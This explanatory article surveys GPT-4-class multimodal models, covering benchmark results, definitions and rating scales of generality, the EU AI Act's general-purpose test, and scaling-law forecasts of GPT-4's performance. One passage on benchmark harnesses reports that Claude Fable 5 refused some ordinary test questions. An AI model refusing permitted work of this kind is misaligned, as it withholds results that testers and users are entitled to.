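# GPT-4-Class Multimodal Models: Capability Forecasts and the Evidence on Whether Current Systems Are Narrow or General

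## GPT-4-class multimodal models and the words narrow, bounded and general

GPT-4 is an artificial intelligence model that the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It is multimodal, meaning that it takes or produces more than one kind of data. It accepts text and images and replies in text. Users can give it almost any task that can be expressed in those forms, from summarising a contract to explaining why a photograph is funny. Other companies released models that matched it within about a year, and people began to speak of "GPT-4-class" models. People have argued ever since over whether such systems are narrow, general or something in between, and partly over what those words mean.

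### GPT-4 at release

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in documents from the internet and licensed collections. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human trainers judged the model's outputs and their preferences guided further training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives few other details of how OpenAI built the model. The company did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training computation or dataset, citing competition and safety, but it described how it had forecast part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

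GPT-4 drew attention for its results on exams written for people. On a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing test for American lawyers, it scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for any of these exams, and the skill seems to have come from pre-training, since the model did as well on multiple-choice questions before RLHF as after it. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 invented facts, made simple reasoning errors, could take in only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model family, this practice of publishing scores and limitations together influenced later releases across the industry.

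OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that training ended in 2022, outside trials of image input began in March 2023, and the broad release followed that September under the name GPT-4V. GPT-4 and GPT-4V are the same system, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists the publications on GPT-4V's exam results, safety and use together. Users could enter text alone, a single image with or without text, or several images with text in between, according to Microsoft researchers in *The Dawn of LMMs* (large multimodal models) (2023).

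A language model turns each token of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and works on the sequence of vectors. An image has to become vectors too. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into small square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, as though the patches were words. A cruder method uses a separate program to caption the image and passes only the caption to the language model, so the model never receives anything the caption leaves out. Douwe Kiela of Stanford University, quoted in Scientific American's *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound. Here’s How*, guessed that OpenAI had connected images to GPT-4 more directly than through captions.

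OpenAI's billing rules indicate roughly how many tokens an image becomes. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, which covers newer models, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is divided into 1,024 patches (32 by 32), and a multiplier of 1.2 raises the billed total to 1,229 tokens. GPT-4V used a coarser scheme. According to a user's calculation in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How do I calculate image tokens in GPT4 Vision?*, each image counted as 85 tokens plus 170 for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so an image that needed four tiles came to 765. In low-resolution mode, an image of any size came to 85 tokens.

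### Which models are GPT-4-class

"GPT-4-class" has no official definition. No other model matched GPT-4 for most of its first year, but then four rivals appeared within four weeks: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted them as GPT-4-class because of their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and their "vibes", the impression they made on people who used them daily. By December 2024, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. One of the two GPT-4-class models he was running on his own laptop, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, takes only text, so a GPT-4-class model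 is not necessarily multimodal.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a firmer measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4 scores 122, and the June 2023 version scores 120, the same as Mistral Large and Claude 3 Sonnet. The November version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal flagship of 2024, scores 129. "GPT-4-class" can therefore fairly be read as a score from about 120 to 130. One could also sort models by the computation used to train them, but many developers do not publish that figure. Epoch AI has had to estimate it for some language models from their benchmark scores, so sorting those models by computation would again mean sorting them by performance.

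The best models of late 2026 are far outside the band. The table's figures come from two entries in Epoch AI's model database, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)*. The right-hand column shows the best result listed for any model.

| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | Best listed, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 122 | 173 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 86% | 88% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) | 92% | 95% |
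| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science questions) | 36% | 97% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 1% | 100% |
| Time horizon (length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a set success rate) | 5 min 22 s | 17 h 25 min |

GPT-4 now ranks 187th of 248 models. Much of the gap between it and the leading models opened after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the leading score then rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has dominated in the same way. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook it, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

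### Narrow and general

A chess program such as Stockfish beats every human player but cannot play draughts or explain in English why its move was good. It is a narrow system, one that performs well only on a single task or a small family of tasks. GPT-4 would lose to it badly. Willison (2024) reported in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that most language models of the time were terrible at chess. Yet GPT-4 could explain the rules, describe a photograph of a board, write the code for a chess website and discuss tax law. A general system performs well across a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody built it for.

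Breadth and peak skill are separate measurements, and a system can have either without the other. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field. Conversely, a general model can have breadth without excelling at a particular task. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, solves 48% of a set of chess puzzles, while the best general model listed solves 83%.

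Researchers have proposed different formal definitions of how wide a range of tasks a general system must handle and how well it must perform them. Without a formal definition, people can agree on every exam score and still disagree about whether a system is general. In March 2023 a group at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, another term with several definitions) in GPT-4. A month later Chatham House (2023), the British policy institute, held that AI had imitated only "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks".

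### Four ways of being bounded

"Narrow" describes only the range of tasks a model can do, not its other limits. "Bounded" is more useful, as long as the writer states the bound. For example, a hypothetical model might pass a bar exam but count 14 cars in a photograph of a car park that shows 17.

The most obvious meaning of "bounded" is that a model is limited by subject. It might be good at law but bad at counting things in pictures. GPT-4's actual results also varied by subject. It scored in the top 1% on a semifinal paper of the American biology olympiad, but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

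A model can also be bounded in its level of skill. It might, for example, count four cars reliably and make mistakes only when there are more than a dozen. GPT-4 had this kind of bound in programming. When OpenAI tested it on exercises from the website Leetcode, it solved 31 of 41 easy ones, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. The bar exam tests legal skill only up to a certain level, so a pass is weak evidence that a model could argue an appeal.

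The problem may instead lie in the conditions, such as the format of the input, the length of the task or the tools available. The same model might count correctly if the user cut the photograph into quarters or let it run a program that detects objects. GPT-4V's low-resolution mode represented an entire photograph of a car park in just 85 tokens. Most models of 2023 accepted no more than 8,192 tokens, or some 6,000 English words, which is enough for a legal exam question but far too little for the file of a large lawsuit. Small changes of format can also matter. The blogger Dynomight, whose work Willison was reporting, came to suspect that language models play much worse chess when the game is presented as a chat than as a text to continue.

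The last bound is that the model does not retain what it learns in a conversation. If the user tells it that there are 17 cars, it can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of its input. It will make the same mistake in a new conversation because the network has not changed. Unlike a trainee lawyer, who gets better over a year of cases, GPT-4 would start every case with the same knowledge, which includes little after September 2021. Developers can reduce this problem by retraining a model or giving it stored notes to read, but both methods rely on something outside the model to retain the information.

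A tester can't tell from one wrong count which of these bounds caused it. To find out, the tester has to vary the test by using fewer cars, supplying a sharper image, giving the model a tool, or correcting it and trying again the next day. Separating the bounds also shows how little we learn about a system from calling it "narrow" or "general". Stockfish is extremely bounded in subject but, measured against people, hardly bounded at all in level. GPT-4 was close to the opposite, covering a wider range of subjects than any earlier system but with firm limits of the other three kinds.

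"Bounded intelligence" does not appear to be an established technical term. The best-known similar term is the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains as rational behaviour within the information and computing capacity of a real organism. Simon's term describes how a limited agent decides, rather than the limits of a system's abilities. Computer scientists often use "bounded" for limited computing power, as in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and the "bounded optimality" of Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether intelligence has a maximum, as it would in a world made only of chess, where nothing can beat perfect play. Ghadamian's *Mode-Bounded Intelligence* uses "bounded" for limits on what a system has authority to do.

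### The vocabulary of testing

Two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, come up often. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. MATH contains competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 version of GPT-4, got 47% right and the best model now gets 98%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)*.

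A percentage score means little without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters a great deal. GPT-4 ranks in a very low percentile on Codeforces, where it is compared with people who enter programming contests. The same performance would look excellent compared with that of the general public, most of whom cannot program.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The table above shows this for MMLU and GSM8K. GPT-4 and today's leader are 51 points apart on the index, but only two percentage points apart on MMLU and three on GSM8K. Epoch AI finds the same problem at the bottom of the range, because a test cannot rank models that all score near zero.

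A high score can also mislead when a model reaches the right answer through a shortcut that bypasses the ability being tested. The shortcut most often suspected is memorization. A minority of GPT-4's exam questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result. It also found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data, and left that benchmark out. Such checks catch copied questions more easily than close paraphrases.

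Finally, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how large the effect can be. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, refused some test questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those, and the pair came first on the firm's index with 64.9. Where testers counted refusals as failures or tested the two models separately, Fable 5 ranked much lower.

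## Definitions and rating scales for generality

Formal definitions of generality differ widely, and the European Union has written one into law. GPT-4 is a good test case because its results are well known and whether it counts as general depends on the definition.

### Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for the common core of the definitions of intelligence that experts had given. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that phrase into a formula. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and responds with an action. Its universal intelligence is

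Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbol π stands for the agent and Υ (upsilon) for its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two moves, up and down, that pays out whenever the agent's move differs from its previous one.

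Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

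Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, and no general method can tell which of the shorter candidates run forever. K also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used for the descriptions, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to make the measure practical.

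Even without exact scores, the formula ranks some systems clearly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which moves have earned rewards in the past would score higher. GPT-4 would very probably score higher than both, since it could read a record of the up-and-down game and notice that alternating earns rewards. But its exam results would add almost nothing to its score, because an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe has about 10^30 times less weight, and a simulated bar exam would take far more than 100 extra bits. GPT-4 would also lose track of the early rounds of a long game once the record became longer than the text it could take in.

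In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this search for a universal scale was a mistake, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He concluded that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that the only scope we can sensibly assess at present is the range of tasks that matter to humans.

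Chollet's other argument, which bears more directly on GPT-4, is that we can't infer a machine's general ability from its skill at a task. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it. But a machine's developers can give it skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and looks up the closest match to any new situation. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game with almost no ability to handle anything unfamiliar. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but once the public could play against it, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days.

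Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Simplified, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Value is the importance the evaluator gives a task. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that one would still have to write, given the simplest program that performed perfectly in training and the system as it was before training. Priors are the share of the solution the system contained from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers the score, so including cookbooks in GPT-4's training data would not hurt its score on legal tasks.

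GPT-4's training on legal texts, however, would count heavily against it. Its knowledge of law from pre-training counts as a prior if we start from the finished model, and as experience if we start from the untrained network. Either way, the denominator of Chollet's formula is large, and a bar exam is probably close enough to the training material to make the generalization difficulty small. GPT-4's high score would then be weak evidence of intelligence, and a newly invented puzzle would be a much better test. Chollet built a set of puzzles on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The formula is no easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's, because it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

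*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. GPT-4 gives some support to that doubt, because someone who needs a contract summarised benefits from what the model knows, however much text it was trained on. Chollet's definition helps predict how well a system will cope with unfamiliar work, but it is a poor guide to how much familiar work the system can already do.

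### Rating scales

A group at Google DeepMind that included Legg later took the opposite view of bought skill. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate what a system can do and disregard how it came to do it. Their table has a column for narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance:

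| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
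| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

In this table, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 of the general column, "Emerging AGI". Later papers disagree about where the table puts models of GPT-4's time, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that it places them as "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI. The mistake is easy to make because the best language models also appear under "Competent Narrow AI", but only for some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that these models were still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy.

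A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few high scores do not raise it. GPT-4's bar exam result, around the 90th percentile of test takers, would be about Expert level for that task, while its Codeforces rating would be Emerging at best. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish each model's mix of levels. Users would learn more from this than from the overall label.

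The paper leaves the hardest parts of the rating open. It contains no list of tasks and no benchmark, and Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, except that it will probably be very high but below 100%. They also apply the human comparison inconsistently. The percentiles should refer to adults who have the relevant skill, but Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Professional illustrators would be a much harder comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons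 with people.

ChatGPT's placement in the general column is also odd, because the column's heading includes learning new skills. GPT-4 learns only within a conversation, so whether it belongs there depends on whether this temporary learning counts.

With only two columns, the table also has nowhere to put a system of middling breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and propose five:

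- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: every human cognitive task

They rate AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. They rate both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3. GPT-4 is not among their examples, but it came out after the model behind ChatGPT-3.5 and scores below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, so it must also be G.3.

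This scale separates breadth from skill more cleanly than some readings of Morris and colleagues do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves describe the DeepMind levels as "levels of generality", although moving from Emerging to Competent means doing the same range of tasks better. But their scale is coarse. It gives the same rating to a model from before GPT-4 and one from the top of the GPT-4 class, and the next level requires "the majority" of human cognitive domains without listing the domains or setting a pass mark.

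### Measuring generality directly

The definitions so far treat generality as a property of the system alone. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, argue that this does not suit multimodal models that people control through prompts. They wrote before GPT-4's release, but one of their examples fits it well. Alice wants to know how many pieces of fruit she has. With a notebook and a calculator she must count each kind and add up the totals, but with a multimodal model she needs only take a photograph and ask. If she cannot think of a prompt that works, though, the model is not general for her, whatever it could do in other hands. They call this human-centred generality and express it as

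V(h, M) is the sum of P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × v(h, M, t, p) over all tasks t and prompts p.

Here h is the user and M the model. The first factor is how likely the user is to need the task, and the second is how likely the user is to come up with that prompt for it. The last is how useful the result is, minus the effort of writing the prompt and checking the answer, and minus the harm from any mistakes.

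Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4's usefulness is 0.8 for drafting letters and 0.2 for counting objects in photographs, and that everyone finds a suitable prompt. A secretary who spends 90% of the time on letters and 10% on counting gets a value of 0.74, while a stock clerk with the opposite mix gets 0.26. A model therefore has no single level of human-centred generality. Schellaert and colleagues accept averaging over a population as long as the evaluator says which population.

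Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality alone. They point out that models' results on ARC puzzles do not match their ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This mismatch is a reason not to substitute one measure for the other, but it does not show which is better. They define generality, at its most basic, as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition does not assume that a fixed set of tasks will stay representative, or that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the scores.

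They defend this with a story about three engineers who build sports robots. The first trains for handball, badminton and polo and does well at all three. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because they make incompatible demands. The story gives only limited support, because the successful engineer was allowed to practise polo and the incompatibility is an assumption of the story.

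Models with the same average score can also differ greatly, since one might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty, calculate the spread of the curve, S, and treat 1/S as a direct measure of generality. The spread is small when a model succeeds on easy tasks and then declines cleanly, and larger when its successes are scattered. GPT-4's Leetcode results, which fell from 76% on easy exercises to 7% on hard ones, give a rough curve of success against difficulty.

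On its own, this number can mislead. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5 by this formula, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a generality of about 0.11. So 1/S can indicate how orderly a model's successes are, but it has to be read together with the difficulty they reach.

### The legal test in the European Union

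The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", so each model must be classed as either general-purpose or not. Article 3(63), which the think tank Open Future (2025) quotes in full, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into a variety of other systems. The article does not specify how many tasks or what level of competence. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as significantly general, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

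The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations took effect. The guidelines classify models mainly by training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gave the threshold as 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images. The working paper for the guidelines had suggested 10^22, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025).

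The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A passage of the guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that exceeds the threshold and generates text, but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. Models built for a defined task such as weather forecasting are also likely to be excluded. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it shows "significant generality". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, criticizes the guidelines for not defining that phrase. In disputed cases, regulators therefore have to consider the range of tasks a model can perform.

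GPT-4 is general-purpose on any natural reading of the Act, because it produces text and works competently on law, code and photographs. Its undisclosed training computation matters more for whether it is presumed to pose "systemic risks", which brings further duties. According to the European Commission (2025), the Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

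### Choosing tasks, weights, people and tools

Anyone who rates generality has to choose which tasks to count, how to weight them, and which people to compare the system with. The table lists these choices alongside the verdict on GPT-4.

| Measure | Tasks | Weights | People | Verdict on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | All computable environments | Halved by each extra bit of complexity | None | No exact score; exams barely count |
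| Skill-acquisition efficiency | A chosen scope | Chosen value of each task | Human tasks set the scope | Exam results heavily discounted |
| Levels of AGI | Most non-physical tasks | Not stated | Adults with the skill | Emerging AGI |
| Five degrees | Human cognitive domains | Not stated | Human abilities set the range | G.3 |
| Human-centred generality | Whatever the user needs | How often the user needs it | The user | Differs from user to user |
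| Average over tasks | A chosen distribution | Probability of each task | None | Depends on the distribution |
| EU AI Act | A wide range of distinct tasks | Not stated | None | General-purpose |

Leaving people out of the definition avoids arguments about which people to compare against, but the resulting score is hard to interpret. Legg and Hutter admit they do not know how well a human would do on their measure. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so some learning programs might score higher than a person. A low score for GPT-4 would therefore not show that it was less general than a person in any sense most people care about.

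The evaluator also has to decide whether tools count. They do under Legg and Hutter's definition, because the formula doesn't limit what an agent contains, so GPT-4 with a calculator is a different agent. Chollet would presumably treat a calculator that the developers supplied as a prior, and give the system less credit for arithmetic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools one step above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but gave the two the same rating for generality.

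The same question arises for the people in the comparison. Morris and colleagues leave open whether these people should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For instance, they might judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids. Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks that exceed human working memory, but anyone can do it with a calculator. A model that runs code will therefore look superhuman at multiplication if the person has to work in their head, but ordinary if they can use a calculator.

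## Forecasts extrapolated from smaller models

The measures in the previous section can only be applied to a finished system. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI forecast part of its performance by extrapolating from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. If such forecasts covered abilities in detail, a developer could learn where a model would fall short before paying to build it.

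### Predicting GPT-4's loss

Developers can tune a small model by training it many times with different settings. This was not feasible for a model of GPT-4's size, so OpenAI wanted training methods whose results on small models would carry over to large ones. As a check, it tried to predict GPT-4's final loss.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

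A scaling law is a formula that relates this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the training computation. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, the loss falls along a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. OpenAI used a power law with a constant added:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training computation, scaled so that GPT-4's is 1. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

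OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It measured each model's final loss on code from the company's own codebase, which was not in the training data, and fitted the formula aC^b + c to the results, where C is a model's training computation as a fraction of GPT-4's. C is 1 for GPT-4, so its predicted loss was a + c.

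An invented example shows how omitting the constant c can make the predicted loss too low. Suppose three small models, with C equal to 10^−8, 10^−6 and 10^−4, have losses of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2. If c is 1, the part of the loss above c is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so it halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. GPT-4 is two more hundredfold steps away, so that part falls to 0.05 and the predicted loss is 1.05. A power law without the constant, drawn through the last two points, would predict about 0.88, which is below the minimum possible loss of 1.

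OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate. This is impressive for an extrapolation over a factor of 10,000, but it is one result from one training run. OpenAI also published the result as a chart without the fitted values, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

### Predicting coding skill

A loss figure means little to someone who wants a working program. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that an average of these rates followed an approximate power law:

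−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The small models in this forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

The logarithm of a pass rate is undefined when the rate is zero. A small model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will most likely have no successes in a test of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every included model solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

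OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. Its forecast for the third-easiest group of HumanEval problems, the only one it shows in a chart, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI hypothesized that the same law holds for every HumanEval problem, but it could not check this on the hardest ones, which matter most for finding the limit of a model's skill.

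Extrapolating from smaller models can also get the direction of change wrong. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one even if the person wins, but the win can mislead a model. Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, so extrapolation would have predicted that GPT-4 would do poorly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

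### An outsider's forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster tried a similar extrapolation using only public figures. The forecaster guessed how much computation OpenAI would use and applied published scaling laws to predict a loss of 1.87. A straight line fitted to the losses and scores of earlier models then converted that loss into a predicted score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The prediction was above the existing record of 75.2% but below GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%.

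The forecaster also expected GPT-4 to handle only text. No scaling law could have corrected that mistake, because the developer decides what kinds of data a model accepts.

The forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score was 7 percentage points too low, or about 8% of the true score, and the forecaster considered it fairly accurate. A reader objected that one should compare error rates instead. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the 13.6% it actually got wrong. The objection is a good one near the top of a scale, where a few points can make a large practical difference. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time makes one ninth as many mistakes as one that is right 91% of the time.

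The forecast's error looks even larger after accounting for faulty questions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Assuming a model loses all of those questions, the forecast implied avoidable mistakes on 14.1% of questions, and GPT-4 made them on 7.1%, about half as many. The assumption is a little too strict, since a model will sometimes match a wrong answer key by luck.

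It is hard to say which step of the forecast failed. The forecaster guessed that training used about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a later estimate was about four times higher. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss on ordinary text, so nobody can check the forecast loss of 1.87 directly. When the forecaster worked backwards from GPT-4's actual MMLU score, the implied loss was 1.85. By this estimate, a difference of about 1% in loss corresponds to 7 points on MMLU, so even an accurate loss forecast can leave a lot of uncertainty about a score.

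### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so irregularities in particular skills tend to cancel out. But a test score usually depends on one skill, and often on getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities they called emergent. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. If abilities develop this way, forecasters cannot tell from small models what a larger one will be able to do. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump in performance.

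For example, if a task's answer is ten tokens long and a model's chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, then as that chance rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. Testers who give credit only for fully correct answers will see almost no success from the weakest model and then a rapid rise, while those who score each token will see steady improvement. OpenAI's use of log pass rates has a similar effect to scoring each token, because in this example the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer is ten times the logarithm of the chance for one token.

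The choice of metric does not seem to explain every sudden jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric. Even when a smoother metric exists, a model's usefulness can still jump. A program with one wrong token often doesn't run, so a model that gets 95% of tokens right may be useful where one that gets 80% right is not. Smoother metrics help forecasters anticipate that gain, as long as the small models show some sign of the skill.

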